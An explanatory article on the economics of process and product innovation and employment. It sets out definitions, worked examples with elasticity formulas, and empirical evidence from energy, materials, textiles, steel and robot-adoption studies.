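# Process and product innovation and employment: why better production methods do not always cut jobs

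## What process and product innovation are, and when an innovation saves labour

In economics, a process innovation is a new or significantly improved method of producing or delivering a good or service. A product innovation is a new or significantly improved good or service that a firm brings to market. A bakery makes a process innovation when it installs an oven that can bake twice as many loaves an hour, and a product innovation when it begins to sell gluten-free bread.

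Process and product innovation seem to have opposite effects on employment, because a better method lets fewer people do the same work, while a new product gives people something more to make. The worry that better methods cut jobs goes back at least to the first industrial revolution, when English textile workers smashed machinery. Economists of the time responded with what Marx later called the compensation theory, a list of ways a market economy might re-employ people whom machines had put out of work. Vivarelli (2011), in *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, sets out that list and the objections to it. He treats job losses as the direct effect of a process innovation, which market forces may or may not offset.

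### How statisticians draw the line

Much of the evidence on product and process innovation comes from company surveys. Europe's official surveys take their definitions from the Oslo Manual, a guide that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes with Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The current edition, the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), defines a product innovation as a new or improved good or service that "differs significantly from the firm's previous ..." and that the firm has put on the market. One of its examples is a service that charges taxi passengers automatically at the end of a ride. A "business process innovation" must also differ significantly from the firm's previous processes, and the firm must have brought it into use. An online ordering system is an example.

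"Business process" covers more than production. The OECD lists six functions in which a firm can innovate: production, distribution and logistics, marketing and sales, information and communication systems, administration and management, and the development of products and processes. A company that reorganises its payroll can therefore count as a process innovator, as can one that automates an assembly line. In Ireland's latest official survey, the Central Statistics Office's *Innovation in Irish Enterprises (IIE) 2024* (2026), the most common process innovation was in methods for processing or communicating information, which 15.2% of firms reported for 2022–2024. An argument about machines replacing production workers applies to only some of the process innovations such surveys record.

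Novelty is judged against what the firm itself has done before. A firm therefore innovates when it adopts a method its rivals have used for years, but not when it buys a second copy of a machine it already owns. Labour is not part of the definition, and an innovation need not succeed or save anything to qualify. The OECD lists lower cost as one motive for changing a process, along with better quality, better working conditions and compliance with regulations.

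### Three hard cases

Whether a robot counts as a product or a process innovation depends on the firm. A newly designed robot is a product innovation for the company that builds and sells it, while a car plant that installs it to weld in a new way has made a process innovation. This follows from the manual's rules that products include things other firms buy for use in production, and that a method can be new to a firm even if somebody else developed it. The previous edition, the OECD's *Oslo Manual* (2005), gives automation equipment on a production line as an example of a new production method. If a survey finds that product innovators hire and process innovators shed staff, the firms that hired may have sold the new equipment to the firms that cut jobs.

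Product and process innovation are harder to tell apart in services, because customers often consume a service, such as a haircut, while the firm produces it. Under a rule the OECD offered in 2005, a firm has made a product innovation if the characteristics of the service have changed, a process innovation if the methods, equipment or skills used to provide it have changed, and both if both have changed. A courier company that puts satellite tracking in its vans to plan better routes has made a process innovation. If it also uses the tracking to let customers follow their parcels on a map, it has made a product innovation too. The rule works well enough when only the service or only the way it is provided changes, as when a firm cuts its delivery costs and customers notice no difference.

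In the remaining case, a carmaker builds a new production line for its first electric model. Under the 2005 guidance, it is clearly both a product and a process innovator. It is harder to say whether the new line saves labour, because that requires a comparison with the previous way of making the same product, and the firm has not made this car before.

Such overlap is common. The Central Statistics Office found that 20.2% of Irish firms had a product innovation, 33.6% had a process innovation and 14.8% had both, so nearly three in four product innovators had also changed a process. Both changes happened within the same three years, but the new product may not have required the new process. Across the European Union, according to Eurostat's *Innovation profiles of enterprises* (2025), 24% of firms with ten or more staff had developed a product innovation themselves in 2020–2022. Another 19%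 had developed a process innovation but no product innovation of their own. This second group is the most useful for studying the effects of a better method separately from those of a new product.

### Two meanings of "labour-saving"

People sometimes call an innovation "labour-saving" because it lowers the labour requirement, which is the amount of labour needed to make one unit of output. They also use the term to mean that fewer people have work once output has adjusted. It is clearer to keep "labour-saving" for the first meaning, and to call an innovation "job-reducing" when total employment falls in a stated firm, industry or economy.

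Suppose a workshop employs 100 people who make 1,000 chairs a week, ten each. A new method lets each of them make eleven. The labour requirement has fallen by about 9%, so the method is labour-saving whatever happens next. What happens to jobs depends on how many chairs the workshop goes on to sell. Employment is by definition output divided by output per worker, and for small changes that gives a handy approximation:

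employment growth ≈ output growth − growth in output per worker

| Chairs a week | Output growth | Output growth minus 10% | Workers actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | −10% | 91 |
| 1,045 | 4.5% | −5.5% | 95 |
| 1,100 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| 1,155 | 15.5% | 5.5% | 105 |

The nine jobs lost in the top row, where output does not change, are the displacement effect. Any rise in employment that the innovation itself causes and that offsets this loss is a compensation effect. The formula is an accounting identity, so it does not show why output or output per worker changed. The workshop might sell more chairs because of a housing boom, and output per worker might rise because the owner closed the slowest bench.

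Whether the workshop ends up in the second row or the fourth depends partly on two quantities. Pass-through (τ) is the share of a percentage fall in unit cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. The price elasticity of demand (η) is the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose wages make up two thirds of the workshop's costs and the new method adds no other expense, so the cost of a chair falls by about 6%. If the owner passes on half of that (τ = 0.5), the price falls by 3%. If η is 1.5, sales then grow by 4.5%, which is the second row, and the workshop still loses five jobs.

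Even before chair sales change, the number of joiners a workshop needs depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative input costs change. If an hour on the cutting machine becomes cheaper and σ is high, the workshop will soon use more machine hours and fewer joiners. If σ is zero, it cannot make this switch, because each chair needs a fixed amount of both.

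### The argument that process innovation destroys jobs

Put in order, the usual case against process innovation runs as follows.

1. A process innovation lets a firm make the same output with fewer inputs.
2. The input saved is labour.
3. Output stays the same.
4. No jobs arise elsewhere.

So employment falls.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. Economists usually leave premise 1 undiscussed because they build it into their definitions. Vivarelli, for example, defines technological change as the ability to make the same amount with less capital and labour. Under the looser definition used in surveys, a factory that installs filters to meet an emissions rule has made a process innovation, even though it may need more inputs than before. But premise 1 holds for innovations that do save inputs, and the interesting disputes are about those.

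The other premises are weaker. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), a review of 127 empirical studies, gives three reasons why a process innovation does not necessarily save labour. The innovation can save inputs other than labour, which contradicts premise 2. Greater efficiency can lower prices and so expand output, which contradicts premise 3. The innovation can also come with technologies that complement human labour and create work in the industries that build the new machines, which contradicts premise 4.

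"Labour-saving" can mean that an innovation reduces the labour needed per unit of output, or that it reduces the total number of jobs. An innovation that saves other inputs may do neither. For example, a dyeworks that finds a way to use less water per metre of cloth may need exactly as many dyers per metre as before. Other innovations are labour-saving only in the first sense. They reduce the labour needed per unit, but jobs survive because lower prices lead buyers to want more of the product, or because workers are needed to build the new machines.

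Hötte and colleagues have a small model that helps to keep this straight. They write output as

Q = A_Q × f(A_L × L, A_X × X)

where L is labour, X stands for all other inputs, and the three A terms describe the technology. A rise in A_L makes each worker count for more. A rise in A_X makes machines, materials or energy go further, and a rise in A_Q gets more output from everything at once. Pure replacement of labour is a rise in A_L while Q stays fixed. A rise in A_Q also lowers the labour requirement, since the same staff now turn out more. That leaves improvements in A_X as the clear candidates for an innovation that saves something else.

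Even these may reduce employment. Vivarelli compares neutral, labour-saving and capital-saving technological change, holding output, wages and interest rates fixed, and finds that employment falls in all three cases, except when a capital-saving innovation is extremely drastic. Whether this contradicts the claim that saving other inputs spares jobs depends largely on σ. If each machine does more, machine work becomes cheaper relative to human work, and a firm that can substitute one for the other will shift towards machines, while a firm that cannot will employ as much labour per unit of output as before. Vivarelli's diagrams also include only labour and capital, so they do not cover savings of water, cloth or fuel. His finding seriously weakens the idea that a capital-saving method is automatically safe for workers, but it has less bearing on the case of the dyeworks.

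Whether employment falls depends on how large the compensation is, so the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Premise 3 is hardly ever exactly true, since some of a cost saving usually reaches buyers and some of them buy more. Yet in the second row of the table, employment fell even though output grew. The same applies to premise 4, since a dozen new jobs at a machine builder do not make up for a hundred lost among its customers. Hötte and colleagues likewise state that a rise in A_L replaces labour only if output does not expand enough.

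Which premise a job falls under can also depend on a company's staffing arrangements. A technician who keeps the new machine running counts towards the workshop's labour requirement if the workshop employs her, but if the machine's maker employs her, her job counts as one that arose elsewhere. "Employment falls" need not mean dismissals. Hötte and colleagues point out that people no longer needed for the old output may find other useful tasks in the same firm, and that past productivity gains have gone along with shorter working weeks.

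### Firm, industry, economy

An innovation can add jobs at one firm and remove them at another, so its effect on employment depends on which firms are counted. Suppose the chair workshop has one rival of the same size, and each employs 100 people and sells 1,000 chairs a week. The workshop adopts the new method, cuts its price and now sells 1,320 chairs, for which it needs 120 workers. The rival keeps the old method and drops to 740 chairs and 74 workers. Of the workshop's 320 extra sales, 260 came from the rival (economists call this business stealing) and 60 are market expansion, meaning sales that neither firm made before.

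The innovating firm has gained 20 jobs, but the chair industry as a whole has lost six. If the company that makes the new equipment hires eight people, the economy gains two jobs. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the process innovation created jobs or destroyed them, depending on whether they counted jobs in the firm, the industry or the economy.

The premises change with the level of analysis. For a single firm, premise 3 is about its own sales, which can respond strongly to price because customers can switch from competitors. An industry as a whole has fewer outsiders to take customers from, so its η is usually lower. In a study of innovating firms, "elsewhere" in premise 4 means everything outside those firms, and Hötte and colleagues warn that studies of a subset of firms or industries cannot detect jobs created outside it. For a national economy, "elsewhere" means only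 foreign countries, but effects there can matter. The review cites a 2020 study by Faber, who found that US robot adoption reduced employment in Mexican regions that relied heavily on exports to the United States.

Some effects appear only across the whole economy. Buyers who pay less for chairs have money left over for other things. But Vivarelli notes, in an argument that goes back to Malthus and Sismondi, that workers who lose their jobs spend less, so lower prices have to make up for that lost demand before they can increase total demand.

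An economy-wide total is also a net figure. In the chair example it rises by two, but the rival has laid off 26 people, and the innovator and the equipment maker may not hire those same people. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos add in the journal version of *Technology and jobs* (2023) that workers typically need time to adjust to new skill requirements, so a technology can hurt employment in the short run even where the jobs eventually return.

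## Process innovations that save materials, energy or capital

New production methods often save fuel, material or equipment rather than labour, contrary to premise 2 of the argument against process innovation. In 1828 the Scottish engineer James Neilson patented the hot blast, which heats the air before it enters an iron furnace. William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The Coal Question* (1865) that the coal needed to make a given amount of iron fell to less than a third of its former quantity.

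Other methods save capital, which includes machines, buildings and stock. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, compares a General Motors car plant in Massachusetts with Toyota's Takaoka plant in 1986. General Motors held about two weeks' worth of parts, while Toyota held about two hours' worth because its suppliers delivered parts as the line needed them. Toyota also used about 40% less floor space per car, and needed 16 hours of assembly work per car against 31 at General Motors. Stock handling cannot explain that whole gap, but workers do not have to store, count and fetch parts that go straight to the line, so a method that saves capital may well save labour too.

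AI can also save energy and equipment. Google reported in 2016 that a machine-learning system from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling a data centre by up to 40%. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve computer programs. It had produced a better rule for assigning computing tasks to Google's servers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

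### What happens to labour when another input goes further

Take the production function of Hötte and colleagues without its general efficiency term:

Q = F(A_L × L, A_X × X)

Here X is a single input, such as timber, electricity or machine hours. Suppose A_X rises by 1%, so that each unit of X goes 1% further, while A_L does not change. Suppose also that the firm picks the cheapest mix of inputs, that wages and the price of X stay the same, and that doubling both inputs would double output.

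Timber that goes 1% further is in effect 1% cheaper, even if a plank costs the same as before. The firm therefore relies a little more on timber and a little less on labour. By the definition of σ, the contribution of timber (A_X × X) rises by σ per cent relative to labour. If output is to stay the same, the extra contribution from timber must exactly cancel the reduction in labour, with each change weighted by that input's share of total cost. Call the cost share of timber s_X, so that the share of labour is 1 − s_X, and call the percentage change in labour l. Then

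(1 − s_X) × l + s_X × (l + σ) = 0

which gives the effect at fixed output:

l = −s_X × σ

Output will not usually stay fixed, though. The cost of a unit has fallen by s_X per cent. If the firm passes all of that on to buyers, sales grow by s_X × η per cent, and the need for labour grows in proportion. Adding the two effects gives

l = s_X × (η − σ)

or s_X × (τη − σ) if the firm passes on only the share τ.

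Suppose material makes up 40% of a factory's costs (s_X = 0.4), σ is 0.3, and a new method makes the material go 10% further. With full pass-through, the results are roughly these:

| Response of buyers | Output | Labour | Material used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (output fixed) | 0% | −1.2% | −8.2% |
| Weak (η = 0.2) | +0.8% | −0.4% | −7.4% |
| Strong (η = 1.2) | +4.8% | +3.6% | −3.4% |

The labour requirement falls in the first row, even though the new method does not speed up the workers, because some factory work consists of conserving material. A joiner may spend half an hour working out how to get one more chair leg from a plank. If a thinner saw blade leaves more usable wood, that half-hour is worth less to the owner, who may stop paying for it. An innovation that directly saves only timber can thus indirectly save labour.

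Innovations that save materials, energy or capital can therefore still reduce employment. With full pass-through, employment rises if η is greater than σ and falls if η is smaller. If the factory in the bottom row passed on only half its saving, employment would grow by 1.2% instead of 3.6%. The condition is different for innovations that save labour, and stricter whenever σ is below one.

The same formula applies to capital, and it agrees with Vivarelli's finding that capital-saving methods usually cut employment at fixed output. Timing matters more for capital than for timber, because a firm often cannot change the number of people it needs per machine until it replaces the machine. The job losses may therefore come years after the innovation.

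A capital-saving method can also create jobs quickly when a factory is turning orders away because its machines are fully booked, a situation the formula leaves out. If a faster changeover between batches lets the machines run for more hours a week, the factory can fill those orders without cutting its price, and it will need people to work the extra hours.

### A check from energy prices

Higher energy prices have the opposite effect to greater energy efficiency, so price changes offer a rough test of the formula. Bretschger and Jo (2021), in *Complementarity between labor and energy*, derived the same expression with the sign reversed: when energy prices rise by 1%, a firm's demand for labour changes by −s_X × (η − σ). They then applied it to data on 11,171 French manufacturing firms from 1994 to 2015.

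They first estimated σ between labour and energy at about 0.8. However, a firm's energy price depends partly on how much it buys, because large users get discounts. When they used national fuel prices to avoid this problem, their estimates were between 0.61 and 0.64. They therefore call labour and energy "complements", meaning only that σ is below one. Firms with a σ of 0.6 still replace some labour with energy when energy becomes effectively cheaper.

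A 10% rise in energy prices was associated with a fall in employment of about 0.5%. According to the formula, η must have been larger than σ for these firms, so lost sales reduced employment more than any switch from energy to labour raised it. Employment fell by about 0.8% in firms that substitute less readily and 0.4% in firms that substitute more readily. The formula predicts a difference in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant when Bretschger and Jo tested it directly.

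Read in reverse, these results suggest that a 10% gain in energy efficiency would raise employment in such firms by about half a per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a firm has to pay for new boilers or better insulation but not for a fall in energy prices. On the other hand, fuel prices also affect a firm's competitors, while an innovation may give one firm an advantage and so a larger gain in sales.

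The effects are small either way because energy is a small part of most firms' costs. If energy makes up 5% of costs and σ is 0.6, a 10% gain in energy efficiency lowers employment at fixed output by 0.3%, or about one job in a firm of 300. Materials usually make up a much larger share of costs, so saving them can have a correspondingly larger effect.

### What firms report saving

*Innovation activities and their effects* (Parvan, 2007), compiled for Eurostat, reports survey data on what innovating firms in Europe said their innovations had achieved. In the figures for 2004, 17.6% of these firms rated lower labour costs per unit as a highly important effect, compared with 9.5% for lower use of materials and energy and 37.6% for better quality. In France, the figures were 34.9% for labour costs and 15.9% for materials and energy, while in Hungary materials and energy came slightly ahead,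 at 6.3% against 4.1%.

Those figures include firms that had only brought out a new product. Spain's statistics office, INE, has asked separately about the aims of process innovation. Lower labour costs per unit were of major importance to 21.7% of firms, lower energy use to 14.1% and lower use of materials to 11.9%. More firms wanted greater capacity (38.1%) or greater flexibility (35.3%). Firms could choose several aims, so adding the percentages for energy and materials could count some firms twice. The percentages also measure how important a saving was to firms, not its size.

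Horbach and Rammer (2019) found in *Employment and Performance Effects of Circular Economy Innovations* that 24.0% of German firms had introduced an innovation in 2012–2014 that significantly reduced energy use per unit of output, and 17.7% had introduced one that did the same for materials or water. Half of the firms with innovations of this general kind, which also included recycling and longer-lasting products, gave the rising cost of energy, water or materials as a reason. Firms say they want to save labour more often than any other single input, but savings of other inputs are too common to treat as exceptions.

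*Measuring the prevalence and direction of innovation* (Garg, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which large language models filled in an innovation questionnaire on behalf of about 600,000 real companies in 40 countries. The models generated descriptions of nearly 6 million new products and process changes. A further prompt then sorted these by whether they were green, labour-saving or labour-augmenting.

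By this measure, more than a quarter of firms had a process innovation, while fewer than 4% had a patent. About 15% had a labour-augmenting process innovation, roughly half as many had a labour-saving one, and 12% had a green one. The green category comes closest to energy saving, but it covers anything related to limiting or adapting to climate change, which could include flood barriers.

The two-to-one ratio of labour-augmenting to labour-saving innovations is not necessarily good news for jobs, though Garg and colleagues describe many of the innovations as favouring workers. They apply "labour-augmenting" to innovations that complement workers or raise their productivity. In economic theory the term means a rise in A_L, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why firms need to rethink the way they measure productivity* explains that this means a firm needs fewer workers for the same output. The chair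 workshop's new method, which in theory is simply a rise in A_L, could go under either of their headings because it both raises productivity and lowers the labour requirement.

Garg and colleagues warn that this method of collection favours firms with a large online presence and does not measure the consequences of an innovation. A company is also more likely to advertise software that helps its staff than software that replaces them. When they compared the models' answers with company accounts, Garg and colleagues found that firms scoring one standard deviation higher on process innovation were about 2.5% more productive, given their labour and capital. The answers evidently contain real information about which firms innovate, but this check does not test whether the labour labels are right.

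### Employment in firms that save energy and materials

Using a 2009 German innovation survey, Horbach and Rennings (2012) found in *Environmental innovation and employment dynamics in different technology fields* that innovations that saved material and energy were associated with higher employment in the firm. They attribute this to lower costs, which made the firms more competitive and so increased their sales. Innovations that reduced air and water pollution were associated with lower employment. Most of these were still "end-of-pipe" technologies, such as filters, which clean up waste after production instead of preventing it.

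This contrast fits the formula well. A single firm's η is often well above σ, so a saving in materials should add jobs. A filter adds to costs without saving anything, which tends to reduce sales. But causation may also run the other way, because a growing firm may find it easier to pay for efficient equipment. Horbach and Rennings reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using a statistical model that allows innovation and employment to influence each other.

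A larger study, *The Impact of Green Innovation on Employment Growth in Europe* (Licht and Peters, 2013), separated the effect of new processes from that of changes in sales, so its results are closer to the first row of the table, where output does not change. It used survey data for 2006–2008 on almost 65,000 firms in 16 countries, and looked at those that had changed their processes but not their products. In manufacturing, new processes without environmental benefits lowered employment by about 4% at a given output, but the study found no displacement in firms where at least one new process had an environmental benefit. In services, it found no significant effect for either group.

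A true loss of 0.3%, as in the energy example, would probably be too small for a survey like this to detect, so the result does not mean that σ is zero. The environmental group also includes both firms that had cut their use of materials or energy and firms that had reduced noise or replaced a dangerous chemical. Still, the difference between the two groups is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better method normally saves labour.

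Licht and Peters also ran simpler regressions that did not separate the channels through which innovation affects employment. They found that employment grew faster at manufacturers with environmental process innovations than at others. This would fit with such innovations displacing few workers and helping sales, though here too the firms may have been growing anyway.

The evidence on end-of-pipe technologies, such as filters, is less settled. In a companion study of Germany, Licht and Peters found no significant trade-off between employment growth and either cleaner production or end-of-pipe technologies. Horbach and Rennings had earlier found an employment loss for air and water innovations, where end-of-pipe technologies dominate.

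Horbach and Rammer dealt with the problem of timing by relating innovations from 2012–2014 to employment in the two years after. At the median, employment growth was about half a percentage point higher in firms that had innovated to save or reuse resources. The difference was 2.6 points towards the bottom of the range of growth rates, and there was none towards the top. These innovations seem to have done more to hold up employment in firms that were doing badly than to speed up growth in the fastest-growing ones. However, the study counted new products, such as goods that are easier to recycle, together with new processes, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from better methods.

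An innovation may save several inputs at once, which complicates all these studies. Horbach and Rammer point out that using less material often means redesigning the whole production process, and that a firm may bring in robots at the same time. IZA World of Labor's *Impacts of regulation on eco-innovation and job creation* describes the reverse case, in which a firm redesigns a process to reduce labour costs and happens to save energy. In the model, A_L and A_X then rise together. If a survey recorded only the energy saving, researchers would wrongly attribute any job losses to it.

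### The miner's job

One objection is that the coal saved by the hot blast would have taken labour to produce. For the ironmaster, coal is an input other than labour, but much of its price pays for the work of miners and carters. If an innovation that saves coal only moves the job loss from the furnace to the mine, premise 2 may be false for the firm but still true for the economy.

The objection is right about where to look, and the numbers can be large. Suppose the factory in the earlier example employs 100 people, and another 40 work for its suppliers making the material it uses. Suppose too that the suppliers' employment moves in step with the amount of material they sell. The table then becomes:

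| Response of buyers | Factory jobs | Supplier jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (output fixed) | −1.2 | −3.3 | −4.5 |
| Weak (η = 0.2) | −0.4 | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| Strong (η = 1.2) | +3.6 | −1.4 | +2.2 |

In the first two rows, the suppliers lose far more jobs than the factory. The German and European studies above would miss most of that loss because they measure employment only in the firms that innovated.

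The total can be better than it looks in the middle row. Buyers there spend about 3% less on the factory's product than before, and they can spend that money on something else. The number of jobs lost at suppliers also depends on the material. Oil from a highly mechanised field supports few jobs per euro spent, and if the oil is imported, those jobs are lost abroad rather than in the country where the innovation takes place.

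*Positive employment effects of increasing material efficiency* estimates these indirect effects for Germany. It uses data on sixteen material-saving innovations and input–output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from every other, to model employment if German industry used the innovations to their full potential. As the title indicates, the modelled effects on employment are positive, but they are a projection rather than a record of what happened to the suppliers' workers.

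A material can also become so much cheaper to use that total demand for it rises. In the factory example, η would have to be above about 2 for the extra sales to use more material than the new method saves. Jevons thought something like this had happened with coal. He wrote that after the hot blast was introduced, Scotland's total consumption of coal for making iron grew tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Railways and steamships were also adding to the demand for iron in those years, so the hot blast cannot account for all of the growth.

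## Lower prices and larger output

After adopting the hot blast, Scotland's ironmasters needed far less coal per ton of iron but burned much more coal in total. The same can happen with labour. If a new method lowers the cost of making a product, the firm can cut its price, buyers may want more, and the firm then needs people to make the extra units. In that case Premise 3, that output stays the same, is false. But the firm keeps the same number of jobs only if output grows enough, and the growth required depends on which inputs the method saves.

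### How much output has to grow

For example, a firm with 100 workers might make 1,000 units a week and sell them for €10 each. A new method cuts every input needed per unit by 20%, including labour, materials and machine time. Input prices stay the same, so unit cost also falls by 20%. The firm could now make its old output with 80 workers, so the displacement effect is 20 jobs. To keep all 100 workers busy, it has to sell 1,250 units a week, or 25% more.

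For small changes there is a simple rule. If the method cuts all input needs by 1%, unit cost falls by 1%, the price falls by τ per cent, and sales grow by τ × η per cent. Subtract the 1% fall in the labour requirement, and

employment growth ≈ τη − 1

so employment rises if τη is greater than one. A 20% change is too large for this approximation, so the table uses exact figures. It assumes that η is the same at every price, which makes sales equal to 1,000 × (10 ÷ new price)^η.

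| η | Share of saving passed on (τ) | New price | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | €8 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1.5 | All | €8 | 1,398 | 112 |
| 1.5 | Half | €9 | 1,171 | 94 |

Output grows in every row, but employment rises only in the middle row. Buyers in the bottom row respond to price as strongly as those in the middle row, but the firm loses six jobs because it keeps half of the saving, which lowers τη to 0.75.

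With full pass-through, employment rises and falls with the total amount buyers spend on the product. They spent €10,000 a week before the innovation. In the top row, they spend €8,944 and the firm employs 89 people. In the middle row, they spend €11,184 and it employs 112.

### When the method saves only labour

Many new methods save little besides labour, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose labour makes up 30% of the firm's costs, and the method cuts the labour requirement by 20% but leaves the need for other inputs unchanged. Unit cost falls by only 6%, so even if the firm passes on the whole saving, the price drops only to €9.40. With η at 1.5, sales grow to 1,097 units and the firm ends up with about 88 workers, compared with 112 under the method that saved all inputs.

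The same 20 jobs are at stake in both cases, but here the firm has less than a third of the price cut with which to win them back. If s_L is the share of labour in total cost, employment rises only if

s_L × τ × η > 1

If labour's share of costs (s_L) is 0.3 and firms pass the full cost saving on to prices, a small cut in the labour needed per unit of output raises employment only when the price elasticity of demand (η, in absolute value) is above about 3.3. For a 20% cut, the elasticity has to be above about 3.6.

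This assumes that the firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0). Otherwise it has a reason to use more labour, because an hour of work now achieves more for the same wage. A furniture maker whose joiners have become faster might buy rougher timber and have them finish it. The condition then becomes

s_L × τ × η + (1 − s_L) × σ > 1

If σ is 0.5, η needs to exceed only about 2.2, and the firm in the example ends up with 95 workers instead of 88.

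The cost of new equipment makes job gains less likely. If machines cost half as much as the wages they save, unit cost falls by 3% instead of 6%, and with fixed proportions η would have to be above about 6.7 for employment to rise. Few whole industries have buyers that responsive to price, although a single firm might.

### Cotton, steel and cars

In 1958 the American broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers and the steel industry over 500,000. By 2011 the figures were 16,000 and 100,000. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, attributes some of the loss to imports but most of it to technology and changing demand. But he also shows that employment in textiles, steel and cars had grown for decades while productivity was rising fast. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton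 cloth increased a hundredfold.

The growth in consumption followed three process innovations: the power loom, which reached American textile mills in 1814; the Bessemer steelmaking process, adopted in 1856; and Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Bessen fitted a demand curve to each industry and estimated η near the beginning and end of his data. The productivity figures come from his longer paper on the same three industries, *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*.

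| Industry | Early η | Late η | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% |

Bessen explains the fall in η by how much people value different uses of a product. People will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are still too expensive, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once the price is low, people already have cloth for nearly everything they want it for, so a further cut adds few uses.

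A simplified version of his model shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. Suppose the possible uses of cloth range in value from 0 to 20 cents a yard, with uses for 100 yards in each one-cent step. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Wages are the only cost, and a worker earns 100 cents a week.

| Price per yard | Yards sold | η | Yards per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
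| 15 cents | 500 | 3 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 10 cents | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 cents | 1,500 | 0.33 | 20 | 75 |

Productivity rises all the way down the table, but employment grows only until η falls to one. Faster technical change is therefore not always worse for jobs. Bessen points out that it speeds up job growth while η is above one, and speeds up job losses only once η falls below one.

His rule that employment grows when η exceeds one treats wages as the only cost. In textiles and steel, prices relative to wages fell roughly in proportion to the rise in output per hour, so other costs per unit must have fallen about as fast as labour costs. Over the long run, these industries were therefore more like the firm that saved on every input, and the harder condition for methods that save only labour does not seem to apply to them.

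The model fits the data closely, though the elasticities are, as Bessen says, very rough. Demand in the model depends on price relative to wages, so the estimates combine the effect of cheaper cloth with that of richer buyers. Bessen also found that the calendar year predicted demand for textiles and steel almost as well as productivity did. He takes this as a sign that short-term swings in demand did not distort his results, but it also means the effect of falling prices is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same century. The rise and fall of employment is well documented, and falling η plausibly explains it, but three industries chosen partly for their rapid growth cannot show how common the pattern is.

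### Why a single firm can grow while its industry shrinks

Like the chair workshop, a firm that cuts its price can take customers from its rivals, so its own η is usually well above its industry's.

Suppose a firm has a tenth of the market, the industry's η is 0.5, and a firm that becomes 1% cheaper than its rivals gains 4% in sales relative to them. If the rivals keep their prices unchanged, a standard model of competition gives the firm an η of

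0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.65

Now the firm finds a method that uses 1% less of every input, and it passes the whole saving on to its customers through a lower price. Its sales grow by 3.65% and its employment by 2.65%. Its rivals each lose 0.35% of their sales and staff. Together they employ nine times as many people as the firm, so the industry loses 0.05% of its jobs.

If buyers switched between firms twice as readily, the innovator would grow more and its rivals would shrink more, but the industry would still lose 0.05% of its jobs. Whether the industry loses jobs depends on its own η, and business stealing only affects which firms lose them. If every firm adopted the method, each would lose 0.5% of its staff.

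### Robots and automation in France and Spain

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but those firms were large and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more in firms that adopted robots than in similar firms that did not, and value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services) grew by about 20% more.

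When robot adoption among a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's own employment fell by 2.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robots added 0.7% to industry employment through the firms that adopted them and removed 3.9% through those firms' competitors, a net loss of 3.2%. With broader industry controls, the net loss was 1.2%. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

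Spanish firms show a similar division. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* summarises a study by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, who used a yearly survey of about 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms had raised output by 20–25% and employment by about 10%. Firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs when the share of industry sales made by robot users rose from zero to one half. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found 15% higher employment in US plants that adopted robots, and job losses in plants that did not.

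The adopters' gains in these studies probably overstate the effect of robots. A firm that expects more orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time, and the Spanish adopters were already larger and more productive than other firms. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not assign robots at random. If adopters also take business from firms without robots, part of the gap between the two groups consists of jobs that the other firms lost. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight and allowed for competition, the adopters' employment gain fell from 5.4% to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant.

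Another French study finds a more favourable result for whole industries. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) studied a wider range of equipment between 1995 and 2017, including computer-controlled machine tools and conveyor systems as well as robots. To better identify cause and effect, they used changes in the productivity of foreign machine makers. When its usual supplier becomes more productive, a French firm has a reason to automate that is unrelated to its own orders.

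By this method, a 10% increase in automation raised a firm's employment by about 3.7% and reduced employment at its competitors. But employment in the industry as a whole rose by about 9% for a 10% increase in automation, or 6% if new and closing firms are left out. Aghion and colleagues found this growth in industries that face strong import competition, but no significant effect in those that face little.

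Aghion and colleagues conclude that French firms were taking business from foreign ones. An industry in one country resembles a single firm in that its customers can switch to or from competitors, in this case producers abroad. This raises η, the price elasticity of demand for its products. In a closed economy, buyers would have to switch from one kind of product to another, which they do much less readily. The researchers calculate that prices in a closed economy would have had to fall far more than they did to explain the growth in sales.

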